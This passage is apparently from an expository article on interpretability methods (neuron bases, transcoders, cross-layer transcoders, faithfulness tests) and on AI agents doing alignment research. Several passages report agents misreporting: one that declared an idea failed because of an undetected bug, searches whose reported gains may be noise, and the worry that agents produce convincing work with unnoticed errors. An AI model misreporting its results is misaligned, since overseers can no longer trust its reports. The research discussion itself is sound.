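Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. The first test set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, though an average over ordinary text can hide greater damage on particular tasks.

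They then grouped each neuron's firings by circuit, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. Two firings count as the same if they do the same job in the network, even if the texts that trigger them look unrelated. Most neurons had either a single group or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others, though some were still polysemantic by this measure.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

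- A judge model used the description to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activations token by token from its description. In the high-activation range, this recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- Agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

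The first test is easier than it sounds. A description of a neuron for Colorado would separate passages about Denver from random text, but separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. The second test is more demanding because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires as well as whether it fires. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible restoration lowered it by 0.08, the simulation would recover about 0.058. Success on the third test is the hardest to attribute to fitting the description to known examples, because the text was created after the description.

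All of this applies mainly to extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% for each neuron. Nanda worries more broadly, in Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Descriptions based on ordinary text are most likely to fail in those cases.

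In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by their outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap read such outputs with the J-lens, a linear map from Anthropic that picks out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

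They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. CLTs have a separate decoder vector for every later layer, partly because crosscoder features seemed to change direction from layer to layer. If a direction means much the same thing at most depths, many of those vectors could be redundant, as Ameisen and colleagues already suspected. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a feature's direction can change while later layers can still use the original one.

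Neurons did fairly well in practical use without any training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models about as effectively with single neurons' output vectors as with trained methods. Neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What transcoders would still be for

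If most neurons have one describable function, the original case for transcoders is much weaker. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted interpretable units that cross the MLP layer and have fixed weights between them, and interpretable neurons meet that description. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so a graph built from them can't contain errors from imitating the MLP poorly, and it needs no error nodes for what a dictionary failed to learn. Interpretable neurons would also help explain why the transcoder features that survive retraining from a different random start are so often copies of neurons.

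The main difficulty is then the number of units. In a model where each token passes through 100,000 neurons, removing the weakest 92.2% would leave 7,800, whereas the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token. Pruning would shrink a neuron graph too, but a person would still have more to read, or would have to trust an agent to read it. Transcoders could be useful for summarizing the neurons. One "red" feature could replace a few ambiguous neurons, and in a CLT, one Copenhagen feature could replace a whole chain. With neurons, the problem of attention would also still be unsolved, because knowing what each neuron means doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another.

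In 2023, researchers who wanted readable units still had good reason to train them. Automated tools could describe hardly any neurons then, and the agents that wrote Goodfire's descriptions did not yet exist.

### Taking apart the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a different object. SAEs and transcoders both describe activations, which exist only when the model runs on some text. Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights into parts, each meant to be one mechanism, so that only a few parts are needed for any given input. In stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of simple matrices:

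$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$, much like a transcoder feature without its threshold. The parts are trained so that, on most inputs, they can be shrunk by random amounts without changing the model's output. If a part can't be shrunk on a given input, the model needs it for that input. The parts must add up to the original weights, so the method doesn't train a separate imitation of the layer. It also applies to attention matrices, which transcoders don't cover.

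Scale has been the obstacle. The first experiments used toy networks with known mechanisms. Later in 2025, Christensen and Riggs recovered the expected two-step induction circuit in a toy transformer. They also located parts of GPT2-small associated with golf and basketball, which is far less than tracing how a model answers a question.

The circuit studies of 2026 mostly use transcoders or neurons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *DifFRACT* trace circuits through per-layer transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues build their graphs with CLTs, and the OpenMOSS team combines transcoders with sparse attention units. *ADAG*, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and Tigges and colleagues use neurons. The study of the German basketball question uses SAEs as a comparison.

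## Does the replacement compute the way the original model does?

An attribution graph describes the replacement model. It explains the original only if both models reach their outputs by the same steps, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. Matching outputs don't guarantee this. Two sorting programs, for example, can return the same list using different operations.

This problem is less acute for SAEs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that an SAE only describes what the activations contain. That description may be awkward for tracing circuits, but it isn't an account of how the model produced the activations. A transcoder does give such an account, because its features replace the computation. Olah writes that researchers underappreciated "what a radical change this was".

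Suppose two inputs to a layer, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in the training text, and the layer copies $a$. A transcoder that copies $b$ instead has no error on that text. Its mistake appears only when $a$ and $b$ differ, either in unusual text or because a researcher changes one of them.

Per-layer transcoders are trained to match the model's MLP output at every layer, which limits how far their computation can differ from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has to match the same outputs, but a feature that reads at layer 1 can supply part of layer 10's output directly, without having to reproduce the model's steps in between.

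*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers call a CLT faithful if its outputs match the original model's, a test that can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. The objection is fair for the 50% agreement on next tokens, but less so for Ameisen and colleagues' other tests, which change something inside the model and examine how it responds.

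### The 2025 tests

In one test, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and recorded how the later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the graphs' influence scores for the same pairs of features. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.72.

That is good agreement, but the figure combines indirect effects, which are a real test, with direct effects, which such experiments confirm almost automatically. The two measures also ignore sign, so a graph could score well even with excitation and suppression mixed up.

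Another test compared the two models as a whole. The researchers made the same change at one token in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the responses of later layers. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 0.4 ($1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$), so the replacement model's response at that layer was probably about the right size but pointed in a somewhat wrong direction.

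The discrepancies compound over later layers, with the direction getting gradually less accurate while the size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales a growing residual stream and the local replacement model doesn't. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on direction and worse on size, so lower reconstruction error isn't a reliable sign of greater faithfulness.

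Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores for direction. The per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the error then grew slightly faster. Neither design is clearly more faithful on this test.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

Averages over many changes can still hide an error in a particular circuit. In the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT merges a long chain of Copenhagen features into features at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features, besides repeating across layers, activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange.

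The two graphs imply different results for the same experiment. If a researcher suppresses the first Denmark feature, the per-layer graph implies that later Copenhagen activity will fall, because Denmark was helping to sustain it. The CLT graph implies that the layer-1 Copenhagen features will keep writing as before, because their activations don't depend on later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here only to the extent that the exchange also takes place in the original model. The per-layer graph is also an imitation of that model, so it can't show whether the exchange takes place there. Merging also makes tracing more robust. If a per-layer dictionary lacks the Copenhagen feature at one layer, the researcher can't trace the path through that layer, whereas a merged feature doesn't need a separate feature at each layer in between.

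### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

To find out whether a CLT can get a circuit wrong, one needs a model whose circuit is already known. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a model whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has two MLP layers, no attention, and four inputs that are each 1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

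$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both neurons are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum is the number of pairs that differ, so subtracting 1 gives $i = 1$ only when both do.

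A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect a pair with equal values and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

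A feature can recognise a single input with one threshold. For $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the sum $a - b + c - d$ is 4, while every other input gives 2 or less, so a feature with a threshold of 3 fires on that input alone. In a CLT, that feature can write $e$ and $g$ to the first layer's output and $i$ to the second's. Per-layer transcoders, which can't do this, also reconstructed the model perfectly, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original neuron does.

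The lookup table gives the right answer for every input, which may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the toy model's answers, but it describes the circuit incorrectly. Erasing the four intermediate values before the second layer makes the original model always give $i = 0$. The CLT still predicts 1 whenever both pairs differ, because its features read the inputs directly.

### Why the loss favours the shortcut

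The sparsity penalty explains why training would choose the table. Suppose a faithful description needs one active feature in each of two layers, both with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1. The shortcut has one active feature that writes with length 1 to both layers. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty applies tanh to the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, here $\sqrt{2}$, multiplied by the activation and a constant $c$. With $c = 1$, the penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$ are:

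| Description | Joint length | Summed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, one per layer | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| One feature writing to both layers | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the layers equally well, so the shortcut has the lower loss. TopK CLTs limit only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors are not penalized.

The researchers consider summing the lengths the most promising fix to try first, because writing to $N$ layers would then incur about the same penalty as having $N$ separate features. The table shows that this may not work with a tanh penalty. Since tanh levels off at 1, one strongly active feature is still penalized less than two, even with summed lengths. That may be why Hansen's informal trial of summed lengths on Qwen3 hardly changed how active features were distributed over the layers. The fix should work better when $c$ is small enough for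 tanh to stay nearly linear.

A lookup table needs a larger dictionary. With ten pairs instead of two, it would need a feature for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ true inputs, while the two-step circuit would need only 21 neurons. But the sparsity penalty depends on active features, and only one of those 1,024 would be active at a time. The penalty therefore encourages such shortcuts, although dictionary size limits them.

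### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in early layers. To check this, the researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT2-small with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active on average. In the CLTs, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly to make the comparison fair, had similar numbers across layers.

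A related pattern appears in attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In graphs built with per-layer transcoders, features from all depths contributed comparably to the model's top prediction, while in graphs built with CLTs, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers. The two sets of transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training could account for part of the contrast.

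The researchers' most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that appears often in training text. Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph has one group of features promoting forms of "sell" and another promoting present-tense verbs in general. The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers, and the researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, while the CLT graph suggests that it relies on memorisation alone.

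The researchers tested whether the present-tense features were specific to this licence by generating 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and 20 controls. The features fired at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The features therefore respond to something general and can influence the output, but as Makelov and colleagues showed, steering can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

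This work began as a one-week research sprint, and the researchers acknowledge its limits. The toy model has only 16 inputs, and lookup tables may be impractical for harder problems. Nobody knows Gemma's true circuit for the licence. Gemma might have memorised the phrase, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate step in the per-layer transcoders would be an artefact.

### Unfaithfulness within a single layer

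Using per-layer transcoders wouldn't remove the problem. Olah's toy model has one layer, which computes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs easily finds the right features, one for each sign of each input. Olah then repeated one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder gained a feature that fires on $p$ and writes $p$. The features for the three individual inputs shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$.

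The original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially, but the extra feature lets the transcoder use two fewer active features whenever $p$ appears. Suppose this feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to all three outputs. On $p$, the transcoder correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If $x_2$ falls to 0.9, the original gives 1, 0.9 and 1, but the transcoder gives 0.9 for all three, because each of its outputs depends on inputs that don't affect that output in the original.

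Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It requires both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. If a CLT appears to show that a model memorised such a passage, the memorisation may have happened in the model, the CLT, or both.

The example with $x_2$ suggests a remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes as well as the outputs themselves. A layer's Jacobian $J$ contains all these responses. Computing it in full would be very expensive, so Olah's method compares the responses to random directions $v$ and adds a penalty proportional to

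$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature, although the three other features remained slightly off. A transcoder could also achieve a spurious match by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, since these would change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. An exact match may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which a good transcoder should leave out.

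On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of an MLP layer with that of its per-layer transcoder. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that copy neurons accounted for nearly all of it, and the remaining features on their own reached only about 0.05. Superposition might explain some of the shortfall from 1, but it is unlikely to explain a score near zero.

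Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in one of their training setups, many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting points. They then started every encoder vector near a neuron's input direction instead. At a dictionary size of about 256,000, this raised the share of features that moderately resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This keeps the dictionary closer to units the model has, but it doesn't yet show that the dictionary traces circuits more accurately.

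The paper that presents the Boolean toy model suggests letting each CLT feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers per feature would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to roughly 400. It would prevent shortcuts across most of the model, but not the one in the toy model, which crosses only two layers. The paper also suggests rewarding features that track neuron activations, but it did not test either change systematically.

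### Do fixed weights describe the model?

Even a faithful transcoder could fail to describe how features interact in general. Dunefsky and colleagues valued its fixed weights for providing such a description. The weights are the same on every prompt, but many of them have no useful role on any prompt.

Crowding in the residual stream causes interference between features. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. Among 10 million random directions, however, the closest match to any given one has a similarity of about 0.08 by chance. Real features aren't random, but crowding still gives some pairs large weights for no functional reason. In the 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

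Ameisen and colleagues correct for this interference by using data on which features fire together. Their simplest correction, expected residual attribution, averages what the source feature contributes over many tokens and counts only those on which the target fires:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\right] V_{ij}$$

TWERA, the version they prefer, gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly. For the game feature, it removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

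But the corrected weights depend on a sample of text, so they lose part of the appeal of fixed weights. A score based on co-activation can't show how an English-surname feature would affect a target if the sample contains no English surnames. It also hides real connections that keep a feature inactive, such as those to Claude's "can't answer" features.

A more direct test is to remove each weight and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Olah and colleagues point out that the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have up to $10^{14}$ ordered pairs, and the researchers worry that they will eventually need billions of features. They suggest that interference may be the fundamental bottleneck for describing a whole model's circuits.

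### Interference in a one-layer model

The direct test is practical in a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

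They scored these weights on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. Helpfulness is how much the prediction loss would rise without the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

For example, when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", "E" should follow "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output instead promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but other paths usually outweigh it, so it does little damage. A better transcoder wouldn't remove the weight, because it connects a token directly to an output without involving any transcoder feature.

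Large weights aren't always misleading. For example, a feature for Chinese text had sensible outputs at the top of its list before any correction. But a researcher can't tell from size alone whether a weight is misleading, and effectiveness was a much better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% still leaves about 50 million weights to interpret, while the original model has only 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half the weights in a random sample had a positive average helpfulness, so a better way of scoring them probably wouldn't shorten the list much. Keeping just enough weights to preserve 90% of the total helpfulness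 would leave an estimated 2.4%, or about 8 million, but the researchers expect removing many weights together to have additional effects.

Turner and colleagues conclude that they need a better set of units as well as a way to filter weights. The fixed weights are useful in narrow domains such as two-digit addition, but they don't yet provide a readable circuit diagram, even of this one-layer model.

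### Repair the CLT or avoid it?

Interference affects per-layer transcoders and CLTs alike, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other, but skipped steps do. Olah distinguishes between failing to capture the true mechanism and capturing it in a needlessly complicated way. He thinks complexity mostly makes the mechanism harder to understand, whereas unfaithfulness undermines the main reason for doing this kind of research. The CLT's shorter paths reduce complexity, but its freedom to skip layers adds a new way to get the mechanism wrong, which is the more serious problem by Olah's standard.

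Ameisen and colleagues accept that risk. They use interventions to check the claims that matter in each case study, and they are optimistic about training directly for faithfulness. The researchers who built the Boolean toy model are more doubtful. They think the current design may have a basic conflict between merging repeated features and preserving intermediate steps, because a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut that skips the computation in between. They still propose repairs, and they recommend comparing CLT graphs with per-layer graphs and with interventions.

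Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. They offer this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that the model itself spreads over neurons in several layers would also look unlike any single neuron, and CLTs were designed to find such features.

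Some researchers choose per-layer transcoders for more practical reasons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses them and notes that CLTs are generally sparser at the same reconstruction error, but take more compute to train and more memory to run. The choice matters most when asking whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it. A CLT can make a calculation look like recall by skipping the intermediate steps, while per-layer transcoders could make a single computation look like several steps.

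## Could a mechanical search or an AI researcher have found the step?

The transcoder changed one term in the SAE's loss, and the CLT changed which layers a feature may write to. If interpretability mostly advances through changes like these, AI systems could soon do much of the work by trying variants and keeping the ones that score well. They may take longer to be able to do it if progress depends on new ideas about what to explain. Ameisen and colleagues expect better circuits to come either from incremental improvements to CLTs or from a "radically different decomposition approach".

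Researchers disagree about how much alignment and interpretability work AI systems can take over. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls automated search promising for safety problems that come down to optimising one or more numbers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, conclude that automating research on such failures may soon be practical. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that alignment research also includes fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends sabotage.

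These positions are closer than they look, because both depend on whether someone can score the result. For transcoders, that means asking what options a search would have had and what score would have led it to the right one.

### The design space as a grid

Four choices are enough to distinguish SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders: how many layers a feature reads from, how many it writes to, which activations it reconstructs, and in which direction it may carry information. Lindsey and colleagues sorted crosscoders in a similar way in October 2024.

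| Design | Reads | Writes to | Reconstructs | Direction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | one layer | one layer | residual stream | same place |
| SAE on an MLP output | one layer | one layer | MLP output | same place |
| Per-layer transcoder | one layer | one layer | MLP output | forward only |
| Crosscoder around one MLP layer | one layer | one layer | MLP input and output | same place and forward |
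| Windowed crosscoder | a few layers | a few layers | residual stream | any |
| Acausal crosscoder | all layers | all allowed layers | residual stream | any |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | all allowed layers | residual stream | same place and forward |
| CLT | one layer | all allowed layers | MLP outputs | forward only |

With three options in each of the first three columns and four in the last, the grid has 108 cells. Some are impossible, such as a feature that reads one layer, writes to all of them and may write only where it reads. A program could list the rest in a fraction of a second. Training them all would take a lot of compute but would be possible. At the 210 chip-hours that Ameisen and colleagues estimate for a CLT on Gemma 2 2B, 108 dictionaries would take about four months on a machine with eight H100s. A search on GPT2-small would take far less compute.

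Starting from an SAE on an MLP output, a program that changes one entry of the grid at a time reaches the per-layer transcoder in one step and the CLT in two.

But this grid benefits from hindsight. In 2023, SAE researchers chose which activations to study, and that choice fixed both the input and the target. Someone had to see that the input and the target were two settings before a program could vary them separately. The grid also doesn't cover skip connections or features that explain attention patterns.

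Finding the right cell would still have given only part of the method. Ameisen and colleagues write that the design space for circuits made of sparse features is large, and they list eight components of their approach. Only two, the use of transcoders and the cross-layer wiring, are choices of cell. The other six are the attribution graph, the freezing that makes its edges linear, pruning, the interface, validation by intervention, and the analysis of weights that hold across prompts.

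### What score would have picked a transcoder?

A program could compare every cell in the grid by inserting each dictionary into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Reconstruction error can't rank the whole grid, because an error on the residual stream and an error on MLP outputs measure different things. But the prediction test doesn't reliably favour transcoders. In the Pythia-160M runs by Paulo and colleagues, plain transcoders raised the model's prediction loss more than SAEs did, although the transcoders' features were easier to interpret. The program's choice would therefore have depended on whether it minimised the loss or maximised the interpretability score.

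Ranking by training loss would also have removed a design that turned out to be useful. The weakly causal crosscoder had a much worse loss for its size than the acausal one, but Lindsey and colleagues kept it because it looked promising for circuit analysis.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that the usual reconstruction and automated interpretability scores can be similar for SAEs on a trained model and SAEs on a model with random weights. A model with random weights has learned no circuits, so scores that are similar in both cases can't show whether a dictionary has captured what the trained model learned.

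None of these scores measures whether a person can follow a circuit from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had to assemble other tests, which they describe as "in many cases new to this work", partly because few others had studied graphs for single prompts. They judge a graph by whether people can interpret it, whether it accounts for the model's behaviour, and whether the model really uses the mechanisms in it. They say these criteria are difficult to reduce to one number. They leave readers to decide whether their groupings of features are sensible, and they chose not to calculate how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain.

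They do have numerical scores for whole graphs, such as average path length and the replacement score, which helped them track improvements and spot prompts that the method handles badly. They rightly don't treat these scores as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". The shortest possible graph connects every token directly to the output, and the CLT's lookup table in the Boolean toy model was a shortcut of this kind. A program designed to minimise path length would produce similar shortcuts and report them as successes. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of undetected error.

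### Was the measure of success the new idea?

The inventive step was arguably the measure, not the network. In 2023, a transcoder was seen as an SAE with a different target and roughly similar scores. Some of the first people to train one dropped it, and it became valuable only once researchers wanted to find circuits as well as features. Ameisen and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that SAEs "decompose representations rather than computations". If so, a search using the 2023 scores could have tried a transcoder without singling it out.

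The reply is that the measure followed from the older aim of finding circuits, which Olah and others had defined by the weights between features. Researchers had also developed tests for circuits. Causal scrubbing, for example, replaces parts of a model's activity with activity from other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the explanation is right. Shi and colleagues proposed that a circuit should preserve the behaviour being explained, contain the parts responsible for it and include nothing unnecessary. These tests had problems, and Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues showing that some faithfulness scores change a lot with seemingly minor details of how one removes components. Still, judging a method by its circuits was not a new idea in 2024.

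For the transcoder, this reply is convincing. The old definition of a circuit implies that one should be able to calculate the direct connection between a feature before an MLP layer and a feature after it from the weights alone. One can check whether a method allows this without training anything or even writing a program. Transcoders do, while SAEs and acausal crosscoders on the residual stream don't, which is essentially why Anthropic's January 2024 note recommended transcoders.

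The reply is weaker for the CLT, because per-layer transcoders already meet the requirement. Preferring the CLT also requires judging that shorter graphs are worth the extra parameters and the risk of skipped steps. The rule against superfluous parts favours shorter graphs but doesn't determine how much faithfulness to give up for them. The scores that favoured the CLT in 2025 were introduced in the same paper as its first full trial, and they increase with the merging that the CLT's loss encourages. A search guided only by the older aim would have narrowed the grid to a few cells, with no clear reason to choose the CLT's.

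### What AI agents managed in 2026

The closest thing to an automated search for better dictionaries is an experiment described in the forum post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. A researcher gave Claude Opus 4.6 a synthetic benchmark with about 16,000 known features and told it to improve SAEs. The main metric was the F1 score, which is 1 if each learned feature fires exactly when its true counterpart is present. The best existing SAE scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher.

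The researcher supplied the question, the benchmark and the metric. Of the five changes behind the improvement, one was the researcher's idea and two were already options in their code. Claude found the other two in published papers. The more impressive one came from LISTA, a 2010 method. The SAE's encoder estimates the active features, runs again on whatever that estimate failed to reconstruct, and adds 0.3 times the result to the first estimate. The researcher had never heard of LISTA but thought it would probably be obvious to an expert in both SAEs and older dictionary learning.

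It isn't clear that any of this helps with real models. The LISTA encoder seemed to break on language models at the strength that worked best on the benchmark, and at lower strengths the researcher couldn't separate its effect from noise. Claude also tended to build on its first successes instead of trying something different, and once declared an idea a failure when a bug had kept the experiment from testing it. More importantly here, all five changes stayed within the SAE's cell of the grid. The benchmark measured recovery of known features, so Claude had no reason to accept a worse score in exchange for better circuits.

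*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a more mechanical search over architectures for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The search used AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic score determines which versions are kept. People designed the task and the score, ran a small search, worked out why its results were worse on held-out data, and then ran a larger one. The search closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. In a comment on the SAE post, one of the probe researchers said that a large early drop in the error they were optimising was just the search "climbing randomness", and suspected that many reported gains from automated research are also noise.

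Chen and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They chose ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and three to five benchmarks for each. Claude Opus 4.8 agents then read the literature, invented training methods and tested them on small models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. Experienced researchers had also submitted ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

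The agents mostly followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Similar agents in early 2024 would have found a literature full of SAEs, and might well have spent their time improving them. Chen and colleagues could push agents away from the usual methods by accepting only those that a judge model rated as novel. In later audits, the novel method did much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. But even these agents, Chen and colleagues write, have "nothing to hill-climb against" without benchmarks to show which new methods work.

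Agents can also use existing interpretability tools. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the feature that best matches a given concept, such as text in Portuguese, among the 131,072 features of a published SAE. Tan and colleagues supplied the concepts, the SAE and the scoring. The agents were good at finding features that fire on the right text, with a top score of 92.9, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. They were much worse at finding features that steer the model towards the concept, with a top score of 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. The agents often misread their own measurements.

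Without using an agent, Birardi and Paulo automated a step that Ameisen and colleagues do by hand: grouping the features of an attribution graph into supernodes. A language model writes test prompts, and fixed rules then group the features by how they respond. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one US state and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model named Austin as the capital. It did so for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 when a person had chosen the groups for Texas, and never with random features. People devised both the rules and the test. Grouping features was tedious work with a clear purpose, which made it a good candidate for automation once attribution graphs existed.

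An agent had a larger part in choosing the questions in an informal project described in *J-space, open models*. Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, extended Anthropic's J-lens to open models with the help of Claude Fable. Elie had a few ideas after reading Anthropic's paper, and the agent suggested more experiments and ran them almost autonomously. One experiment measured how long a change at one layer keeps affecting later output. On sequences of 128 tokens, the effect of a middle layer in a Qwen model seemed to last, and its strength at a distance of 96 tokens was still 0.56 times its strength at 12. On sequences of 4,096 tokens, that ratio was 0.26, so much of the apparent persistence had come from the short window. This mistake was caught within the project, but Elie discussed the experiments with the agent and may share the credit. No fixed score guided the work, but the method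 and most of the open questions came from Anthropic.

### When nobody supplies a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, come closest to the situation of 2024. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at an approach, and the agents had no metric to optimise. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

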